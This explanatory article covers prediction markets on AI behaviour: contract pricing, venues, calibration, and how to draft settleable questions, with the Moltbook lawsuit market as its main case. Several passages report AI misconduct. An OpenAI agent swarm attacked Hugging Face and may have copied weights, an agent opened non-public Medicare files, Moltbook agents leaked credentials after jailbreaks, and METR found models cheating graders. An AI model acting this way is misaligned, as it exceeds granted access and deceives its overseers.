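# Prediction markets on AI behaviour: how crowd probabilities are collected, seeded, revealed and read

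## What a bet on AI behaviour is and what its price is meant to say

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. Traders pay more for a contract they expect to pay out, so its price can serve as a forecast. The Iowa Electronic Markets are an early public example, and Google, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Eli Lilly ran prediction markets internally before the present boom. Public exchanges now handle billions of dollars in trades a month, and news organisations increasingly quote their prices.

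A small part of this trade concerns artificial intelligence. Early in 2026, for instance, users of the exchange Polymarket could bet on whether an AI agent from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would sue a human in a US court by 28 February. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, counted 1,372 traders and $663,000 in volume (the total value of their trades). Such a lawsuit is an AI behaviour milestone, meaning a stated act or result of an AI system that people can check by a set date.

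### From purchase to payout

Every contract has two sides, Yes and No, and the two buyers together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. *Working with Event Contracts*, a beginner's guide from the US exchange Kalshi, gives an example in which one user pays 60 cents for Yes, another pays 40 cents for No, and whoever is right receives $1. Both pay in advance, so neither can lose more than their stake. On Polymarket, according to its documentation, $1 of collateral creates two digital shares, one Yes and one No, which holders may sell at any time before the market ends. Resolution is the ruling on whether the event happened, made under criteria written beforehand. After resolution, each winning share pays its holder $1 and each losing share is worth nothing.

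Suppose a Yes contract on whether some AI agent will file a lawsuit by the end of the year costs 20 cents. Ana thinks one will and buys 100 Yes contracts for $20. Ben doubts it and buys the 100 matching No contracts for $80. If an agent files, Ana collects $100, a profit of $80, and Ben loses his $80. If none does, Ben collects the $100, a profit of $20, and Ana loses her $20. Either of them can sell before the market is settled. If the Yes price rises to 35 cents in the summer, Ana can sell her contracts for $35 and keep a profit of $15 whatever happens afterwards.

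Let *p* be the true chance of a lawsuit. Ana's expected profit in dollars is 100*p* − 20, and Ben's is 100(1 − *p*) − 80 = 20 − 100*p*. Both are zero when *p* is 0.20. If the chance is really 30%, Ana can expect to gain $10 and Ben to lose $10, and anyone who knows this has a reason to buy Yes until the price reaches 30 cents. If the chance is 10%, they have a reason to buy No, which pushes the price of Yes down. This is why people read a 20-cent price as a 20% chance. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, write this as *p* ≈ E[*X*], where *p* is now the price of Yes and *X* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, with the condition that the prices of Yes and No sum to 1.

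Readers can check whether a price is a good estimate of probability by counting how often contracts at that price win. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) gives an example in which $1,000 buys 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each, which pay $10,000 if they win. A trader who makes ten such bets and wins one gets back exactly what he staked. If 10-cent contracts won much more often than one time in ten, buying them would be an easy way to profit and the price would be a poor forecast.

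In practice the two prices do not sum to exactly $1. The percentage Polymarket displays is normally the midpoint between the highest offer to buy (the bid) and the lowest offer to sell (the ask), so a contract with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents appears as 37%, although the lowest price on offer is 40 cents. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed 66% for the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so a pair that pays $1 cost $1.056. Fees add to the cost. Under the general formula that Kalshi filed with its regulator in 2022 (0.07 × contracts × price × (1 − price)), Ana would owe $1.12 on her $20 purchase, which would raise her break-even chance from 20% to a little over 21%. These costs are one of several reasons why a price is only an approximate probability.

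### Three kinds of question about AI

Some contracts depend on how an AI system scores on a test, some on what an AI company does, and some on how a system behaves.

Bets on test scores are the easiest to settle, though forecasters can still disagree widely about the outcome. One Kalshi market pays on whichever company's model leads the coding table of LiveBench, a public leaderboard that regularly rewrites its problems so that models cannot recite memorised answers. Kalshi takes the reading at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026 and ignores later revisions. According to a report from Taiwan, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Anthropic's contract traded near 60 cents in late August, when its model Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic only a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also gave a 9.5%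 chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, in which case all nine existing contracts would pay nothing.

Bets on what a company will do can usually be checked against its announcements and press coverage. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket's traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of that month, a price that 24/7 Wall St. reported to investors in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Even for these bets, the wording can leave the outcome in dispute. Traders staked more than $59 million on whether Polymarket itself would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. That November the company quietly admitted a small group of testers. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) recounts that traders disagreed over whether this made the platform "live", and the dispute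 went to a blockchain vote.

Questions about the conduct of AI systems are the hardest to settle, because often no public record of it exists. The developer holds the logs, and investigators have to work out whether the system acted on its own or on a person's instructions. One example is Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...*, which is about the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and whether it copied out any of OpenAI's model weights, the files that make up a trained model. In a copy of the page from 9 September, 14 forecasters together put the chance at 7%. This is the chance that a theft both happened and will be confirmed before 2027. A forecaster would answer 7% if they believed there was a 14% chance that a theft had happened and an even chance that a real theft would come to light in time. They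 would also answer 7% if they believed there was a 7% chance of a theft and that it was certain to come to light. A No at the end of the year would therefore not establish that no weights were copied.

### The venues and their size

Polymarket and Kalshi take real money and match traders through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Manifold uses play money and lets users write the questions. Metaculus has no trading, and its *FAQ* says it is not a prediction market. Members state probabilities, the site combines them into a community prediction (a median that gives recent forecasts more weight), and each member receives a score once the answer is known. Metaculus tournaments pay cash prizes for accuracy.

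Real-money prediction markets have grown fast. Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026) gives Kalshi's own figure from May, an annualised volume of $178 billion. That is about $15 billion a month, more than three times the rate six months earlier. Polymarket traded roughly $10.3 billion in April, up from $3.8 billion a year before. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted 435,672 settled markets on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered and more than 150,000 daily users. Many of those markets were still small, and the median drew only $5,817.

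Manifold and Metaculus are harder to compare with these because neither has a dollar volume. Comment counts give some idea of Manifold's scale. *StakeBench* (2026) finds that Manifold peaked at roughly 3,000 comments a month in 2023, while Polymarket had 123,040 in June 2025. Metaculus says only that it has thousands of forecasters.

Most of the money bet on Kalshi is on sport. An essay in *Asterisk* (2026) puts sport at about 90% of Kalshi's volume, while Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, gave 81% for Kalshi and 37% for Polymarket in January 2026. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts trades rather than dollars, using data up to the end of 2025, and puts sport at 66.7% of Kalshi's total. None of these sources lists AI separately. The nearest category in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) is science, with 20,330 Polymarket markets compared with 357,359 for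 sport.

The best available figure for AI comes from Asterisk, which counts some dozens of markets on which laboratory will have the top model by a given date. Their combined volume on Kalshi and Polymarket was $25 million from January 2024 to early March 2026, which is less than 0.05% of the $54.4 billion wagered on Polymarket alone. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the $25 million leaves out other AI questions, but the share would still be below 0.5% if the true AI volume were ten times as large. Individual contracts have grown since then. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that more than $8.7 million had been traded by mid-August on Kalshi's contract for the best AI at the end of the year, with Anthropic's Claude at 66.2%.

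AI is a more prominent topic on platforms that don't use real money. Technology accounts for 8.1% of the Manifold comments in *StakeBench*, and Metaculus lists artificial intelligence as one of its six main subjects.

The venues are separate markets, so a quoted probability needs the name of its venue. Gebele and Matthes found that about 6% of events appear on more than one platform, and that equivalent contracts trade 2–4% apart on average.

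### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, one in five of the events they put at 20% should happen. The Brier score, a slightly different measure, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

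To illustrate with the three prices from the examples above, we assume, only for the arithmetic, that Anthropic tops the coding table and does not pause training, and that nobody confirms a theft of weights.

| Question | Probability | Supposed outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads LiveBench coding | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 |
| Anthropic pauses training in October | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 |
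| Theft of OpenAI weights confirmed | 0.07 | 0 | 0.0049 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.3249, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.108. If another company had topped the table, the first squared gap would have been 0.36 and the score 0.175.

If the three probabilities are well calibrated, we should expect about one Yes, since they sum to 1.07, and the example has one. A forecaster who answered one third to every question would have matched that frequency too, but with a much worse Brier score of 0.222. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely. Three questions are also too few to establish calibration. Asterisk describes checking it on a more useful scale, by taking 100 markets at 70% and seeing whether about 70 of the events happen.

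### Whether anyone outside uses the numbers

Scholars have long argued for taking market forecasts seriously. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered, local knowledge better than a central planner could. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars wrote that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". A price also moves as soon as news arrives, and anyone can later compare it with what happened. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme, while markets put the probability of a strike that week at 58%. The bombers were already on their way. One such success is little evidence of calibration, but it does show what an outsider might learn from market prices.

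People disagree about whether outsiders do look at these prices. Asterisk's essayist, who counts himself among the optimists, considers AI milestones a promising subject because markets could produce information about them that nobody else does. But he finds the existing AI contracts too poor to help a firm choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation. Many cover a single week, and Kalshi settles them by Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous answers rather than on objective task scores. His stronger evidence comes from Metaculus, where he was chief technology officer. Over more than ten years, it has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on subjects chosen for their importance, yet they have had minimal effect on institutions, which gambling cannot explain. He now runs a company that supplies AI forecasters and expects chatbots to displace the markets,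 so he has an interest in the conclusion.

Prediction markets seem to be getting wider attention. Reuters reports that investors increasingly consult them before buying or selling, and 24/7 Wall St. told its readers that a 40% chance of a training pause at Anthropic was too high to ignore. But the 24/7 Wall St. item repeated a post by Polymarket, and a headline is much stronger evidence that people saw the number than that anyone sold shares because of it.

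Alexander, who had predicted that such markets would transform society, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he did not "feel revolutionized". He did not fault the prices, and thought a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would soon lose power was probably about as accurate as existing knowledge allowed. His possible explanations were that the news media had not yet noticed the markets, that few decisions depend on the difference between 20% and 40%, that the change had come without anyone noticing, or that the exchanges list the wrong questions. He would rather see answers to questions such as whether the AI bubble will burst and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. His list includes questions that are long-range, conditional or hard to resolve. For AI, the wrong-questions explanation looks the most convincing, because traders have put millions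 of dollars into leaderboard contracts, while the question of whether a swarm of agents had stolen OpenAI's weights had attracted 14 forecasters.

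## Writing a question about AI behaviour that can be settled

Traders who bet on how an AI system will behave are also betting on how someone will apply the market's written rules. Two traders who expect the same behaviour can still disagree about the price, because one expects a generous ruling and the other a strict one. Careful wording reduces this disagreement before trading starts.

### The drafting steps

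The writer has six things to decide, and this order helps because each choice limits the next.

1. Name the actor. "An AI" may mean a model, one running copy of it, or a product with a person at the keyboard.
2. Name the act, using a verb that an outsider can check, and list the near misses that do not count.
3. Name the evidence, and which source prevails if two of them conflict.
4. Name the judge, and whoever hears an appeal.
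5. Set the deadline, with an hour and a time zone, and state whether the act alone or also its confirmation must fall before it.
6. Decide what happens if evidence arrives late: how long the judge waits, and whether anything can reopen the ruling.

A question about a person can identify the actor by name, as when a contract on the site Accrue asked whether Donald Trump would sue over the New York Times/Siena opinion polls by 28 February 2026. A question about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their owners, needs to define the actor because agents have no such fixed identity. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that the site listed more than 1.6 million agents by early February, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. Gal Nagli of Wiz told her that he had directed his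 own agent to register a million users. A question about "ten agents" on such a site could be about ten people's systems or about one person running a script.

A market question can be hard to settle if its verb is undefined. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders put more than $47.3 million into Kalshi's market on who would perform there and over $10 million into a similar one on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B then appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics. According to a headline on Fortune's *Polymarket* page, Kalshi called the cameo ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out. The law firm Steptoe uses the case to show that a yes-or-no question can still contain an undefined term.

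"File" has the same weakness when an AI agent is involved. In May, the British company JustClaim (2026) announced that AI agents could file small claims through its service. But the agent only prepares the claim. A human reviews it, signs it and pays, and JustClaim sends it to the court. Any of the three could count as the one who filed. "Write" is even less precise. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a working paper that sampled 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026 and flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 as likely to contain AI-generated text. The condition for a Yes on whether an AI will "write a lawsuit" would therefore already be met when the contract opened.

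An agent's own account is weak evidence of what it did. Nagli found that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a post on Moltbook. Cohney (2026) points out in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* that a person can type the same posting commands, and thinks humans probably drove the most viral posts. Even a post written by a real agent may be fiction. Reason (2026) quotes an owner whose agent described a conversation with "its human" that never took place.

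Proving that an agent acted on its own is harder than proving that something happened. Manifold users can bet on whether an agent running OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot), the software behind most Moltbook accounts, has been proven to have copied data out without its operator's help. A commenter noted that a known security flaw made such a theft possible, but this doesn't prove that an agent did it unprompted.

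### The Moltbook contract, clause by clause

The rules for Polymarket's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* were drafted more carefully than one would expect from the title. They cover most of the six steps, and Struct reproduces them in full.

The plaintiff had to be "identified in the filing as an artificial intelligence agent associated with Moltbook". An agent was associated with Moltbook if it operated there, or if court records or credible reporting identified it as a Moltbook agent. The filing's wording is easy to check, but this test lets whoever writes the complaint decide whether the plaintiff qualifies. The defendant had to be a human being, which excluded companies.

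Two further clauses can conflict. The first allowed a person or company to file explicitly on an agent's behalf, provided that the papers clearly named or described the agent as the plaintiff or the real party in interest (the one whose claim it is). The second excluded filings in which the supposed agent was really a human using a bot's identity, unless court records or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that the plaintiff was an AI system. Suppose that Ana writes a complaint, puts her agent's name at the top and signs as its representative. Under the first clause, the question resolves Yes. If the agent had no part in the complaint and Ana invented the grievance, the question arguably resolves No under the second. The rules contain no test for telling the two cases apart, and they don't require the agent to have asked for the suit.

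The definition of the act is the best-drafted part of the question. Someone had to officially file a lawsuit in a court of a US jurisdiction. Demand letters, arbitration demands and administrative complaints did not count. A qualifying suit counted whatever its outcome, even if the plaintiff withdrew it or a judge dismissed it because software cannot sue. The court did not need to recognise the agent as a person.

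These clauses mattered for anyone who traded on the market's title alone. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?*, published by the crypto news site Yellow, explained that a lawsuit remained legally implausible because US law gives the right to sue to people and legal entities. That is a good reason to expect an agent to lose in court, but it didn't justify buying No, because the contract paid out if a lawsuit was merely filed.

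The rules put official court records first as evidence and allowed "a consensus of credible reporting" as an alternative. They did not define a consensus or state which source would prevail in a conflict. Press reports could be misleading. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* stated that one agent had "officially" filed a lawsuit over unpaid overtime, and a few lines later described the same episode as a viral legal threat. A No was also hard to establish from court records, because a case in any court in any US jurisdiction would count. Whoever judged the question could not search them all and would have to infer a No from the lack of reports.

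The deadline was 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 28 February 2026. The rules named no judge, so any dispute would go through Polymarket's usual procedure. They also did not cover a suit filed before the deadline but discovered in March. This gap is less serious because the court's date stamp would reliably show when the suit was filed.

### What somebody filed, and how the price moved

The reports point to a suit in Orange County, North Carolina. VnExpress' *Moltbook* dates it to 1 February and says an AI agent, through a legal representative, accused its operator of causing damage in a joint software project and not paying for its work. Kenh14's *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa*, also Vietnamese, adds that the claim was for $100 and that the representative acted as a "next friend", a role courts normally use for children and people who lack mental capacity. Kenh14 uses a phrase meaning "reportedly"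 throughout, and names neither the next friend nor the person sued. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026), from a legal technology trade site, mentions "what appeared to be a lawsuit" and dismisses it as a stunt.

No court record has turned up to confirm any of this. The reported date, 1 February 2026, was a Sunday, when courthouse counters are normally closed, so the complaint may have been filed electronically or the reports may contain a mistake. The safest statement is that somebody probably filed a complaint in an agent's name at about that time, and that a human must have helped.

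The price history is also patchy. Yellow's article reports that the contract rose from 19% to 45% within a day, while other reports gave about 70%. Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026), time-stamped 2:13 a.m. on 1 February, reports that the probability had "once soared to 100%". Whatever the time zone, the reported day of the filing had barely begun in North Carolina. Perhaps traders heard about the suit early, or one trade in a thin market briefly pushed the price very high. Wallstreetcn may also have looked at another contract, since it gives the question a slightly different title.

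The 14% sometimes given as the start of the climb comes from a poor source, PredictLab's blog post *The Silicon Litigant*. The post treats Moltbook as a single agent rather than a network, quotes an unnamed "FinTech lead" at Bloomberg, and places the 14% on the way down from a peak of nearly 60%. The evidence therefore only weakly supports a steady climb from 14% to 19%, 45% and then 70%.

Struct shows Yes trading at 99.9 cents in the last trades. One account bought 3,337 Yes shares at that price, risking about $3,334 to gain $3.34. Another paid $1 for 1,000 No shares. Nobody would make the Yes bet without being nearly certain of a Yes ruling, so the market very probably resolved to Yes. The official resolution remains unconfirmed, and the price is only a forecast of it.

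### A lawsuit that a trader could arrange

Yellow also reports that traders noticed, while the price was still rising, that anyone could make the market resolve Yes by filing a lawsuit, however baseless.

Suppose arranging the suit costs *c* dollars and a Yes share costs *p*. Someone who buys *n* shares and then files the suit makes *n*(1 − *p*) − *c*, which is positive once *n* exceeds *c*/(1 − *p*). If the suit costs an assumed $200 and shares cost 19 cents, the buyer needs 247 shares, costing $47, to come out ahead, and makes $610 with 1,000 shares. At 45 cents, the buyer needs 364 shares and makes $350 with 1,000. Buying pushes the price up, so these figures are somewhat optimistic, but the amounts staked are small enough that this matters little.

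Suing in the lower courts is cheap by design. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *A Citizen's Guide to Small Claims Court* describes courts that decide disputes of up to $10,000, usually without lawyers and within about a month. A $100 claim would qualify, though it is not clear that this one went to such a court. One person anywhere in the country could also bring about a Yes, and nobody could prevent it. A rational price for such a contract should therefore start high and rise as more people hear of it, regardless of what AI agents are doing.

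None of this shows that a trader arranged the North Carolina suit. The next friend might have wanted publicity, a test of the law or a joke. But all of these explanations concern a human's motives, so the contract was a poor measure of AI behaviour. It could have been a better one if the rules had required evidence that the agent proposed the suit, chose the claims or drafted the papers without instructions. As written, it mostly measured whether at least one person in the United States would put an agent's name on a complaint within a month, so a price of 45% was not evidence that agents were becoming litigious.

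A case from November 2026 shows what the rules would have missed. Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, sued Meta for $75,000 after Facebook suspended his business pages. His AI agent, Baby Mia, had contacted a senator's office, federal regulators, several lawyers and the press, and then helped prepare the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*. Thomas says the agent sent more than 100 messages and that he sent very few, if any, himself. Raw Story's *Trump ally in court after his rogue AI's complaint campaign* (2026) reports his stronger claim that the agent "authored" the suit.

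If Thomas' account is right, Baby Mia took far more initiative than anyone has shown for the agent in North Carolina. But under the Moltbook wording, the question would still have resolved to No on his suit, even with a later deadline, because the plaintiff was a man, the defendant was a company, and Baby Mia runs on Meta's Muse platform with no reported presence on Moltbook.

Exchanges can ban people who have control over an outcome. Kalshi suspended Mark Moran, a candidate for the US Senate, after he traded on contracts tied to his own campaign. He sued for $15 million, and *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Kalshi asked a federal court in Virginia on 30 November to dismiss the case. Such a ban works when the exchange can list the people who control the outcome. For the Moltbook contract, that list would have included every adult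 in the country who could fill in a court form. When a ban can't work, the question itself has to guard against manipulation. The writer should compare what it would cost a stranger to bring about a Yes with what the stranger could win, and choose a different act if the cost is a few hundred dollars.

### When the evidence arrives after the deadline

Unlike lawsuits, which leave a dated public record, most of what AI agents do is recorded only on private computers. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

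If there had been a contract on whether an AI agent would open non-public government files by 31 August 2026, and this incident had been the only one that could qualify, the ruling would have depended entirely on the contract's wording. By the deadline the act was 74 days old, but the government concerned did not know about it.

| Rule for late evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The act and its public confirmation must both fall by 31 August | No |
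| The act must fall by 31 August, and the judge rules the next day on what is public | No, although the event had happened |
| The act must fall by 31 August, and the judge accepts evidence until 30 September | Yes, if OpenAI or the government publishes the facts by then |
| The act must fall by 31 August, with no rule about evidence | No at first, then probably a dispute |

The first contract is sound, as long as its title includes the word "confirmed". Its price, like Metaculus' 7% for a theft of OpenAI's weights, is the probability that the act both happens and is discovered. It should therefore have fallen towards zero in late August, and traders who sold would have been right. The second contract appears to be about the act but resolves on confirmation, so anyone who later checked forecasts against its outcome would be scoring them against a false No.

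A waiting period has to be long enough for the kind of event in question to be discovered. If an agent had opened the files on 31 August and the government had again taken 84 days to discover it, the government would have found out on 23 November. A month's wait would have been too short, and 90 days would have been enough with only six days to spare. Waiting that long also locks up everyone's money and gives insiders more time to trade on what they know. One incident isn't enough to settle on a number, but it suggests that the few days exchanges often allow are too short for events inside a company's own systems.

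Two contracts are better than one if the organiser has the resources to run both. The first pays if the act happens by the deadline, and allows a long time afterwards for evidence to emerge. The second pays only if the act is also public by the deadline. If the first trades at 15% and the second at 6%, the prices imply a 40% chance (6/15) that the act, if it happens by the deadline, will be public by then. Safety researchers may find that figure as useful as either price.

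A disputed contract about bitcoin shows what happens when the rules leave this choice open. Polymarket's traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. After the deadline, Strategy disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The market still resolved to No on 3 June, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

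Two holders of Yes shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued in a New York state court on 3 July (index number 158389/2026, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*). They claim that Polymarket added a clarification after the event that changed the question from whether Strategy had sold to whether anyone had publicly confirmed a sale by the deadline. ReadWrite reports that they also object to Polymarket keeping trading open after it posted the clarification. According to The Block, they also argue that the original rules named information from Strategy as the primary source, and that the company's own filing met that description. The court has not yet tested these claims.

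A confirmation rule lets a market close promptly, and traders don't have to worry about a document that may appear months later. But it has to be in the rules from the start, because it lowers the value of Yes. According to the plaintiffs, Polymarket settled their contract on whether the sale had been confirmed, when they had paid for one on the sale itself.

The No came from a vote run by UMA, a blockchain system for deciding questions of fact. First, a proposer states the outcome and deposits a bond. If nobody objects within a set time, the proposal stands, which is why UMA calls the system an "optimistic" oracle. Anyone who objects must also post a bond. On Polymarket, the first objection normally leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to the holders of UMA's token. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, with each vote weighted by the tokens the voter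 has committed. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and the others lose a small part of their tokens.

The payments give voters a reason to guess how others will vote. When the rules are clear, voters can expect most people to follow them, and the system works well. If the rules are ambiguous, voters look for something else to agree on, and an official clarification from Polymarket is the natural choice. This makes Polymarket an informal judge even though the token holders cast the votes. A token holder can also own shares in the disputed market. For someone writing a question on Polymarket, the equivalent of naming a judge is therefore writing rules that a stranger with money at stake and little time would read in only one way.

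### When one test gives three results

Even a question about a published test score can be hard to settle, because the organisation may publish more than one figure. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

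Cheating here means getting a passing mark without doing the task, for example by exploiting a weakness in the program that checks the answer. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, which lowers the horizon, count it as a success, which raises it, or leave it out, which usually gives a figure in between. The highest of METR's three figures is at least 24 times the lowest.

A contract might cover whether METR will report a time horizon above 24 hours for any model by the end of June. If GPT-5.6 Sol is the only candidate, the contract resolves to No on the lowest figure and Yes on the other two. With a threshold of 100 hours, only the highest figure gives a Yes. All three figures are METR's own, from the same evaluation, so naming METR as the source does not determine which one counts. Token holders would have to decide how to treat cheating, a research question that the evaluators had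 left open.

The writer can state in one sentence which METR estimate will settle the question. The sentence could say that the judge will use the estimate that counts cheating runs as failures, from METR's first report on the model, and will ignore later revisions. The contract should also refund the stakes or name a substitute if METR stops publishing that estimate or changes its set of tasks.

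The choice of estimate changes what people are forecasting. Counting cheating as failure is closer to asking how much work the model can do without cheating. Someone who worries about AI systems that deceive their evaluators might prefer a separate question on how often the model cheats, since the gap between the 11.3-hour and 270-hour estimates is evidence about its behaviour.

### A poor question rewritten

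In early 2026 a Manifold user asked, "By March, will >10 agent on moltbook be jailbroken and share sensitive information?" This is a good subject because it concerns how agents behave, it matters for security, and no single filing could settle it. In a copy of the market page, the probability was 65%.

It is unclear what the 65% refers to. Jailbreaking usually means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. One commenter claimed to have seen several agents post access credentials in public threads, sometimes in answer to innocent questions. The commenter added that whether these agents had been jailbroken depended on the definition, since some had shared the credentials willingly. Two traders could read the same threads and settle the market in opposite ways. The question also does not specify what information is sensitive, whether one owner's eleven accounts count as eleven agents,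 or how anyone would know that software had written the posts.

A version that a stranger could settle might read:

> Will investigators confirm by 29 May 2026 that at least 11 AI agents with different owners each posted a working password or access key on Moltbook between 1 and 28 February 2026 (Eastern time), after another account had asked for information?

The rules beneath it would follow the six steps:

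1. An account counts as an agent only if investigators who have seen the server logs or the owner's own logs conclude that software composed and sent the post, and that no person told it to reveal the key.
2. Any request from another account counts, whether or not it was a trick. A key counts if the organisation that issued it confirms that it worked when the agent posted it. Invented keys and keys created for a test do not count.
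3. The evidence is a public report by Moltbook or by a security company with access to the logs. Screenshots and agents' own statements do not count. If two reports differ, the judge uses the lower number.
4. A named person who holds no position in the market makes the ruling, and a second named person hears any appeal.
5. The posts must fall between midnight at the start of 1 February and 11:59 p.m. on 28 February.
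6. The judge waits up to 90 days, until the end of 29 May, and rules Yes as soon as a sufficient report appears. Without one, the ruling is No, and later reports do not reopen it.

The revised question replaces "jailbroken", which nobody could observe, with a request from another account. Requiring 11 owners makes the outcome harder to arrange, but 11 friends could still do it, so the organiser should also bar people who run Moltbook agents from trading.

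The new question also requires proof, so its title begins with "Will investigators confirm", and it will probably trade well below the old one's 65%.

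## Choosing how to collect the probabilities

Once a question has rules that a stranger could apply, the organiser needs a way to turn many people's opinions into one number. Exchanges let people trade with each other through an order book, or with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. Forecasting sites ask members for probabilities and score them later. Research institutes survey experts they have picked. The choice of method affects who pays for the forecast, how many people must take part for it to be useful, and whether anyone can gain by reporting a probability they don't believe. This choice matters a good deal for questions about AI behaviour, which often draw few participants and depend on evidence in company logs.

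### Order books

Consider a contract on whether investigators will confirm by the end of the year that an AI agent stole data without instructions from anyone. A trader posts an order stating how many contracts she wants and the worst price she will accept. If a matching order is already waiting on the other side, the exchange pairs the two and they trade at once. Otherwise her order stays in the book until someone takes it or she cancels it. Suppose the book looks like this:

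| Offers to buy Yes | Offers to sell Yes |
|---|---|
| 50 contracts at 34 cents | 30 contracts at 40 cents |
| 100 contracts at 30 cents | 70 contracts at 45 cents |
| | 200 contracts at 60 cents |

Suppose the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer is 37%. Ana wants 100 Yes contracts immediately, so she buys 30 at 40 cents and 70 at 45 cents, for a total of $43.50. The lowest remaining offer is 60 cents, so the midpoint jumps to 47%. Her purchase doesn't show whether she thinks the chance is 46% or 90%. The new midpoint mostly reflects the gap she left in the order book, so Gebele and Matthes warn against treating such prices as a continuous measure of probability.

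An order book needs no subsidy, because traders put up all the money. It does need market makers, who keep offers open to both buy and sell, and they take part only if they expect a profit. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that they can revise or cancel their offers when news arrives, which a formula can't do. If a company publishes an incident report, for example, the price can move within seconds without any trades.

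The Iowa Electronic Markets, Kalshi and Polymarket all use order books, though Polymarket started with an automated market maker. According to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), Polymarket gave three reasons for switching: to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, to support orders at a stated price, and to grow without subsidising each market. On Polymarket, an operator now matches orders on its own computers, and the trades settle on a blockchain.

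When few people are interested in a question, an exchange's order book can be nearly empty. A question about how AI agents behave that attracts 14 forecasters on Metaculus might attract no market makers, and the exchange would then show a very wide gap between buying and selling prices, or no price.

### The logarithmic rule

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to trade without a counterparty, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A formula sells shares to anyone at any time, and the organiser covers its losses. Let *y* be the number of Yes shares outstanding and *n* the number of No shares. The cost function is

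*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

where *b* is a number that the organiser chooses. A trader pays the difference between *C* after the trade and *C* before it. The price of a tiny purchase of Yes is the rate at which *C* rises with *y*:

*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

The price of No has the same form with e^(*n*/*b*) in the numerator, so the two prices always sum to 1. The larger *b* is, the more money it takes to move the prices.

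For example, a market with *b* = 100, *y* = 0 and *n* = 219.7 shows 10%. Ana believes the chance is 30%, so she buys Yes shares until the price reaches 30%, which takes 135.0 shares. Her purchase raises *C* from 230.3 to 255.4, so she pays about $25.13, or 18.6 cents a share on average. If the event happens, she collects $135 and makes $109.86, and if it doesn't, she loses her $25.13. By her own estimate, her expected profit is 0.30 × 135.0 − 25.13, or about $15.37.

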